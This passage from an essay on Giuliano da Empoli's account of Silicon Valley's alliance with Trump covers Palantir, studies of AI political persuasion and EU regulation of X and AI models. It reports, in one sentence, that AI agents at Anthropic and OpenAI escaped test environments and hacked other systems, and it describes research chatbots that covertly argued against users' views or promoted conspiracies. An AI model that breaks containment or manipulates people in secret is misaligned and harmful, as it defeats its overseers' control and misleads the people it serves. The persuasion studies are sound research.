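Other writers explain the industry's move to the right more simply, as self-interest, without supposing any deep kinship with Trump. FlowingData (2025) quotes a *Washington Post* analysis of political giving by the 100 richest Americans, which found that many tech billionaires rebelled against the Biden administration's criticism and policing of their industry. Trump wooed them by embracing cryptocurrency and promising to limit AI regulation. Walker concludes that many of them supported him out of "fear or greed rather than ideology".

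Not everyone accepts this. The economist Paul Krugman, in *Enshittification and the Bitterness of Billionaire Bros*, doubts that Biden's regulation drove tech chiefs away. McGillis (2026), in *How liberals lost tech*, dates the break to before Biden took office. Justin Gilmore, in the Verso essay *Class Struggle and the New Tech Right*, objects that greed does not explain the break, since Biden had assured rich donors that "nothing would fundamentally change" for them. That objection seems weak, because Biden made the promise as a candidate in 2019 and his regulators later challenged mergers that tech companies wanted.

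A second explanation is the end of low interest rates. Venture capitalists buy shares in young companies that lose money, and profit when those companies list on the stock market or a larger firm buys them. Splinter's *The Political Economy of Why Silicon Valley Turned MAGA*, written during the 2024 campaign, argues that high interest rates made unprofitable start-ups expensive to keep funding and harder to sell. Trump had called for rates of "zero or less". This could help explain why Andreessen spent $5.5 million on electing Trump, but Google and Meta had plenty of cash and did not need rescuing.

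The third explanation is that the tech chiefs turned right when they saw their own staff turn against them. JS Tan, a doctoral student at MIT, and Clarissa Redwine, who helped to found a union at the crowdfunding company Kickstarter, argue this in their book *Against Tech Oligarchy* (2026). *De la résistance des travailleurs de la tech contre l’oligarchie* (Guillaud, 2026) presents extracts. From 2017, engineers protested against military contracts, demanded carbon targets and supported lower-paid drivers and warehouse workers. They wanted a say in what their employers built, and at Google they forced the company to give up a weapons project. Twitter's employees also pushed through the ban on Trump against the wishes of its chief executive, Jack Dorsey.

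The downturn of 2022 gave them their chance. Musk bought Twitter and cut 80 per cent of its workforce, which ended an attempt to form a union there. Microsoft then dismantled its AI ethics teams, and Zuckerberg restricted political discussion on Meta's internal platforms. Josh Marshall, in Talking Points Memo's *Back Inside the Silicon Valley Class War*, gives one reason the cuts were so easy. A factory that lays off workers soon makes fewer goods, but a software company can run for some time on code it already has. Marshall adds that the largest companies' growing monopoly power had made well-paid programmers less likely to get rich at the next start-up, and that those who no longer expected to become owners began to think like employees.

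Schneider argues in *Tech’s Turn to Trump was a Labor Story* that tech leaders moved right because "they want more power over their workers". This accounts well for the anger that Silverman describes among men who had every material reason to be content, but less well for their choice of Trump, because Musk broke Twitter's workforce under Biden without help from Washington. Labour law may connect their desire for power over workers to their support for Trump. In January 2024 SpaceX sued to have the federal labour board's structure declared unconstitutional, after the board accused it of illegally firing employees who had criticised Musk.

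Durand's explanation is the closest to da Empoli's. Both see a rupture, but Durand traces it to the interests of one part of business, while da Empoli starts from a type of person. Durand argues that older companies invest to cut costs or meet demand, while the largest tech companies invest to make others depend on them, then charge for services that hospitals, banks and governments cannot do without. Trump's role is to free this "most bullish fraction of capital" from federal control. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's requirement that developers of risky AI systems share their safety tests with the government, and he soon told regulators to encourage investment in cryptocurrency. Durand thinks the project has a very narrow social base and will provoke resistance, including from other businesses.

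Durand wrote a week after the inauguration and expected Trump to strengthen private interests at the state's expense. The visa fee and the treatment of Anthropic show that Trump is willing to do the opposite. Unlike an argument from character, though, Durand's account can explain why a cautious manager and a man like Musk might back the same policies.

These explanations mostly apply to different people. High interest rates and cryptocurrency may have motivated the investors who gave money early, and fear probably motivated the managers who came late. The labour explanation accounts for much of the resentment among those in between. Da Empoli's theory is most useful for Musk and perhaps Thiel, who seem to want a different political order and not just a friendlier government. If fear and greed keep most tech chiefs with Trump, they will drift away as he weakens, whereas a structural alliance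 would pass to his successor.

### Karp's duty to the state

Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, gives a reason for working with governments that gets no serious attention in any of these accounts. In an essay for UnHerd, Patrikarakos (2025) reads Karp's book *The Technological Republic* alongside da Empoli's, casting Karp as the conquistador and da Empoli as the Aztec scribe.

Karp argues that technology companies owe the American public more than consumer products, because the public gave them "vast license" over much of the economy. "Free email is not enough," he writes. He also expects the country's adversaries to build AI for the battlefield whether or not Americans do. He concludes that Silicon Valley's engineers have an "affirmative obligation" to help defend the nation and define what it stands for. Karp thinks many of them refuse military work because they have absorbed an elite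 culture in which people believe in little beyond personal success.

Patrikarakos replies that an engineer may refuse military work for strong moral reasons, especially after Iraq and Afghanistan, and that distrust of government is an old American tradition. Anthropic's limits are a good example, since they applied to two uses of its models and left the rest of its military work open. Karp could still be right about the debt. His argument is also a reply to da Empoli on one point, because Karp wants a stronger army and a more capable state and so is not trying to abolish either. Palantir has worked for Democratic presidents as well as Trump.

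Karp's argument becomes troubling when he discusses how the state should make decisions. He observes that America's adversaries have leaders who are "closer to founders" than to politicians and "behave as owners" of their countries, which lets them act quickly. He also claims that committees create nothing of lasting value. Patrikarakos asks what democratic government is, if not a committee of elected officials. On this point, Karp closely resembles da Empoli's portrait of him. A duty to serve the state is compatible with accountability only if someone can tell the servant to stop, and Karp, who sells what he says the nation needs, says far more about serving than about who could stop him.

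### The founder

Da Empoli has since turned his attention from Musk to Palantir. In *Le Fondateur*, his novel inspired by Thiel, a former political adviser enters the magnate's inner circle. Atlantico's *« Le Fondateur » de Giuliano da Empoli* (2026) describes its subject as an almost Faustian pact between the kings of the algorithm and the political world. The title, which echoes America's founding fathers, is a gibe at entrepreneurs who like to call themselves founders. In Montreal in November, da Empoli said that such men want to found "a new human condition" and set its rules (Glorieux, *European author Giuliano da Empoli explores Silicon Valley's pursuit of power*, 2026, English version of the interview).

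He now focuses more on how the alliance works in practice. Palantir received early money from the CIA's investment arm, and critics have attacked its work on software for Trump's deportations. Da Empoli argues that governments risk losing control of military operations, borders and intelligence when they rely on such a company to organise sensitive information. This argument is narrower than the one about structural convergence and easier to defend, because it does not depend on tech chiefs resembling Trump or even liking him, and anyone with access to the contracts could check it.

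The novel also diminishes its magnate, who da Empoli told Glorieux can design instruments that will govern the world but cannot speak to the woman he loves. Tonkin (2026), in the critical essay *Giuliano da Empoli*, finds da Empoli "enthralled" by the men he attacks and suspects that warnings of a tech-led apocalypse make "good box-office". Tonkin quotes the novel's line about a "handful of men" who adjust human experience as if they were turning a dimmer switch at home. This is a memorable image of unaccountable power, but it leaves out the governments that buy the technology. Palantir's software helps to deport people because an elected government ordered the deportations and pays for the software.

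## Why, in his account, do democracies give way, and must they?

Da Empoli thinks most democratic leaders never made a deliberate choice about the technology companies, as a government at least does when it buys Palantir's software. He says they fawned on tech chiefs when they could have regulated them, overlooked how much cheaper it is to attack a democracy online than to defend one, and offered procedure to voters who wanted results. The book treats it as more or less settled that democracies will give way. He has been less gloomy in interviews since then, and on the whole he was right to change his tone.

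### The selfie

In the prologue, da Empoli sketches a scene in which a tech oligarch steps off his private jet in a foul mood. He has to waste time on a politician, whom he sees as an obsolete tribal chief, when he could be working on some post-human project. The politician receives him with great pomp, spends most of a short private meeting begging for a research centre or an AI laboratory, and settles for a hasty selfie.

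In a 2025 interview with the Catalan newspaper Ara, *The miracle, and its spectacle, is the political promise of today's leaders*, da Empoli said that the politician's submission is more cultural than economic or technical. In his account, the politician has accepted that he is the past and the visiting oligarch is the future, while the oligarch comes only because a law might still affect him and there are public contracts to win. The oligarch's reasons for coming fit badly with the Aztec comparison.

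Da Empoli also told Ara that the begging "never works", which is too strong. In January 2018 Emmanuel Macron entertained foreign executives at Versailles. Google announced an AI research centre in Paris, and Facebook promised another €10 million for the laboratory it had opened there in 2015. Two of the three founders of Mistral, France's best-known AI company, later came from that laboratory. A president who courts such investment may be doing what his predecessors did to attract car factories.

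A government that courts tech leaders surrenders to them when it gives up a rule to win their favor, and the prologue has no example of that. France came close in 2023, when it joined Germany and Italy in trying to replace binding European rules for the most capable AI models with codes of conduct. But the French government was mainly trying to protect Mistral, a French AI company, so it acted more out of national ambition than awe of Silicon Valley.

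Peter Kyle is a better example. As Britain's technology secretary in 2024, he said governments should approach the largest companies with humility and the statecraft they use towards other states. In his *Financial Times* essay, da Empoli mocks Kyle's "unapologetic submission to tech bosses" and compares his dismay at Elon Musk's London speech to that of a "betrayed spouse". A reviewer in the Italian magazine *Doppiozero* spreads the blame more widely, suspecting that the oligarchs are only exploiting a technology that now advances by its own logic, and that they succeed because the rest of us let them and even revere them as gurus.

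### Cheap attacks and expensive walls

In the essay, da Empoli uses a military comparison to argue that the internet has made attack cheaper than defence. He extended the comparison more hopefully when he spoke to Ara. In the early sixteenth century, he said, heavy artillery could breach any city's walls, but engineers then designed walls that could withstand it, and Italy became relatively peaceful. He thinks democracies could do something similar with digital technology.

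The history is less comforting for small states than he suggests. Siena spent so much on the new walls in the 1550s that it could neither finish them nor pay for an army to relieve the city, and it surrendered in 1555 after a long siege. If the comparison holds, good defences exist, but a small republic may be unable to afford them alone.

It is much less certain that online persuasion moves voters than that cannon knocked down walls. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested one version of it on 3,160 people. For eight weeks, some used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and a third group used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation with one that openly tried to persuade them. The eight weeks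 of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, and the single open conversation moved it by 21.

The result suggests that a chatbot does not easily influence people in passing, even when they consult it for two months. Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because they assigned people to persuasive conversations that a chatbot cannot force anyone to have.

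But they tested only one kind of attack, on one policy. If participants seldom discussed economics with the chatbot, that may be why the effect was small. The experiment did not cover large numbers of fake accounts, the harassment of a candidate or a platform owner's power to decide which posts people see, all of which are closer to what da Empoli means by a campaign of aggression. It also did not measure votes. Donald Trump won Wisconsin by less than one percentage point in 2024, so even a small effect could matter if it carried over to voting. But changing someone's mind about one policy is usually much easier than changing their vote.

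AI is very persuasive in direct conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, compared AI systems with professional canvassers and world-championship debaters in almost 19,000 conversations. The AI systems were more persuasive, even when the humans chose their issues, prepared in advance and stood to earn £1,000 bonuses. They were also nearly three times as good as professional fundraisers at raising real donations for Save the Children. Their advantage seems to have come from producing a lot of information quickly. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

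The difficulty is getting voters to talk to a chatbot in the first place. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, counted the cost of reaching people as well as persuading them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, gives their estimate as $48 to $75 for each voter persuaded by AI, against $100 by traditional campaigning. That is a useful saving, but still far from da Empoli's claim that a campaign of disinformation "costs nothing". Simon also describes a British study of more than 42,000 people in which tailoring arguments to the individual made little difference, which casts further doubt on Cambridge Analytica's claims.

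Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that every campaign and intelligence agency can now use these systems, but finds no evidence that the systems are persuading people outside experiments. This should reassure us somewhat, though a successful covert campaign would be hard to detect.

Da Empoli also exaggerates when he calls defence "almost impossible". In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that chatbots could talk people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them, but that a later correction undid the effect. Instructing the model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies. In the two studies of *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), with 3,208 participants, a short general notice about AI persuasion made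 people harder to persuade. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a stronger warning, a card shown before the conversation that disclosed the chatbot's aim and exact instructions. The card reduced persuasion on all 60 British policy issues tested, while a simple label had little effect.

These defences cost almost nothing, but their use depends on either the goodwill of a chatbot's owner or a law. The owner decides what instructions the chatbot receives and what users see before they start typing, and an owner who wanted to mislead users would be unlikely to give them the card.

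### The tattoo manual and the lawyers' party

Da Empoli's remaining explanation is that leaders like Trump promise voters a political miracle. In theology, he writes, a miracle occurs when God intervenes directly, bypassing the normal rules to produce an extraordinary event. These leaders break rules, and often laws, to have a visible effect on a problem that ordinary government has failed to solve. The act must also look reckless, since a measured response would be the work of a mere technocrat. Da Empoli illustrates this with a story from Goethe about an old Duke of Saxony whose advisers begged him to think before an important decision. The duke replied that he wanted neither to reflect nor to ponder, "otherwise why would I be the Duke of Saxony?"

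Nayib Bukele's treatment of El Salvador's gangs is the clearest case. Da Empoli says Bukele replaced the penal code with "a tattoo manual" and imprisoned 80,000 people without trial. He told Ara that the videos of humiliated prisoners, some of whom perhaps should not be there, are the spectacle that completes the miracle. Bukele himself has said that the authorities released about 8,000 innocent people.

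Salvadorans did get a lower murder rate in return. The official rate fell from about 18 per 100,000 people in 2021 to below two in 2024, and Bukele won re-election that year with more than 80 per cent of the vote. But the rate was above 100 in 2015, so most of the decline came before the mass arrests began in March 2022, and some of it before he took office. He also had little need of tech chiefs. In 2021 his party used its large majority in the legislature to dismiss the constitutional judges, which did more than TikTok to leave the prisoners with nobody to appeal to.

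Da Empoli argues that opponents of such leaders make things worse by complaining about broken rules. Supporters already think the rules protect an elite, so the complaint confirms what the leader has told them. His example is the American Democrats, whom he calls "the lawyers' party". He cites the *Financial Times* columnist Janan Ganesh, who observed that Tim Walz, Kamala Harris's running mate, was the first Democratic candidate for president or vice-president since 1980 without a law degree. None of the four Republican presidents in that period was a lawyer. In 2024, da Empoli says, anger about inflation, illegal immigration and class contempt overwhelmed a platform built on democratic procedure, minority rights and the lawsuits against Trump.

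The claim about law degrees is wrong. Al Gore left law school without a degree, and Jimmy Carter, who was on the ticket in 1980, never went. The comparison is also lopsided, because da Empoli counts every Democratic candidate but only those Republicans who became president. Bob Dole and Mitt Romney, who lost, earned law degrees, as did Dan Quayle, Mike Pence and JD Vance, who became vice-president.

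"Swept away" also overstates Trump's victory, since he won the popular vote by about a point and a half. Governing parties lost ground across the rich democracies in 2024, whoever led them, and rising prices are probably the simplest explanation. In Britain this benefited Keir Starmer, a former chief prosecutor whom the book introduces as a grey-haired London lawyer.

Da Empoli is right that a lecture on procedure does not answer someone who cannot pay the rent. But he underrates what lawyers can do after an election. Brazil's Supreme Court convicted Jair Bolsonaro of plotting a coup about two weeks before the essay appeared. Da Empoli lists tariffs among Trump's illegal miracles, and in February 2026 the American Supreme Court struck many of them down, though Trump soon imposed others under a different law.

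### Has the window closed?

Da Empoli states flatly, in a line quoted by Opex News, that the chance to put a system of rules in place has passed. He adds in the prologue that whatever needs regulating will from now on be regulated by fire and sword.

Brazil had already given him a reason to doubt that democracies must give way. In August 2024, Supreme Court judge Alexandre de Moraes blocked Musk's platform X nationwide after it refused to suspend certain accounts and name a legal representative. X complied with his orders within six weeks.

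The European Commission followed in December 2025 with a €120 million fine on X after a two-year investigation. Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, describe it as the first penalty under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission found that X's paid blue checkmarks could mislead users about who had been verified, that its advertising archive was inadequate, and that it obstructed researchers seeking public data. In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan to correct the violations, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026).

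This is regulation without violence, but it is modest. The fine was roughly half of what Musk spent on the American midterms between July and mid-October. More importantly, the decision dealt with transparency and not with how X ranks posts, which gives an owner most of their power over public debate.

The Commission has larger powers over AI. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their makers. The fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). Reuters (2026) cited a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents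 got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

Regulators can struggle to use the powers they have. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) says some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts this kind of testing outside the law. The Commission has also hesitated. In September 2025 it postponed a €2.95 billion fine on Google for several days after its own trade commissioner reportedly objected, at a delicate moment in tariff talks with Washington. Two months later it proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems by more than a year.

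Washington has given the Commission reasons to hesitate. Less than three weeks after the fine on X, the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States. One was Thierry Breton, who had overseen the Digital Services Act as a commissioner, and the others worked for groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation. In September 2026 the Justice Department applied to support X's attempt to have the fine annulled. Cook and Chan quote Brett Shumate, a senior official there, as saying that the United States "will not tolerate" European efforts to control American companies. The Commission replied that the EU had a "sovereign right" to make such laws and that it would defend the fine in court.

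The visa bans are the more worrying of the two. Anyone may argue before a European court, and the judges can rule against both Musk and the American government. A visa ban doesn't require a court, and it shows every official and campaigner that they may suffer personally for enforcing or defending a European law.

None of this shows that it is too late to regulate. The fine still stands, and X has agreed to change. But enforcement has become riskier. Da Empoli's comments to Ara six months after the book came out fit this record better than the book does. He said that regulation would have been easy in past decades and is much harder now that the alliance of predators is part of the American government, "but it's still possible".

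### Europe's leaders and the remedy

The critic in Liberties finds the book too kind to Europe. The critic argues that da Empoli flatters European readers and wraps them in "a blanket of complacency" by concentrating on American companies and foreign autocrats. In the critic's view, he passes over the continent's own turn to the right, its deportations and its leaders' humiliations before Trump. The critic also faults him for observing that freedom's defenders are unprepared without asking why or what they could do about it.

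The charge is largely true of the book. Opex News, though it admired the book, also says it offers no solution. Da Empoli told Ara that he had deliberately painted a very dark picture to provoke a reaction.

Outside the book he has been harder on Europeans. Besides mocking Kyle, he complains in the *Financial Times* essay that the technocrats who run the EU and most of its member states pretend they can meet Trump's challenge by negotiating "a few technical agreements". In his view, Trump and the tech chiefs want regime change in Europe too. But he still names hardly anyone, and he barely criticizes Macron.

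In an interview with Ara, da Empoli praised Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, for openly opposing the big technology companies and seeing them as a question of power as well as business. He contrasted this with France, Britain and Germany, the closest he comes to criticising Macron on the subject. Sánchez has since gone some way to supporting this praise by proposing, in February 2026, to ban children under 16 from social media and make platform executives personally liable for illegal content. Personal liability would address accountability more directly than another fine on a company. But da Empoli had come to the interview straight from a meeting with Sánchez, so his praise will not reassure readers who think he is too favourable to people who give him access.

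His larger remedy is European unity. He told Prospect that he had become "sort of a European federalist, which I wasn't before", and that Europe has the more advanced political model because it has already tried empire and autocracy. He did not say which powers he would move to Brussels. A more federal Europe could resist American pressure better than 27 separate governments, but it would also give more authority to the technocrats who, by his account, do not understand what they are facing.

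Cecilia Rikap, who wrote a book about Google, Amazon and Microsoft, would start instead with the roots of corporate power. In Green European Journal's *Freeing Europe from Cloud Giants* (2026), she says that far-right figures such as Musk and Alex Karp "shout very loudly" and sometimes distract from those roots. In the interview's introduction, the deeper change is the economy's move to the cloud, where firms and governments rent computing from a few companies. This is a fair warning to da Empoli's readers, because a Europe that fined X every year would still run much of its business on computers rented from American companies.

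Da Empoli's answer to dependence is a coalition of countries, "from Canada to Brazil", that would adopt AI and other digital technology on terms compatible with democracy. He points out that the printing press had very different political effects in imperial China, Reformation Europe and the Muslim caliphates, so a society can partly influence how a technology affects it. *Digital Sovereignty Is About Power, Not Self-Sufficiency* (Alemanno, 2026) makes a similar but more precise proposal. It argues that Europe should be able to choose its dependencies, shape their terms and act with partners when someone threatens those terms, but need not make everything itself.

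Canada's experience shows why partners would be useful, and how much persuading those partners might need. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its new tax on large technology companies, and Canada, negotiating alone, dropped the tax two days later.
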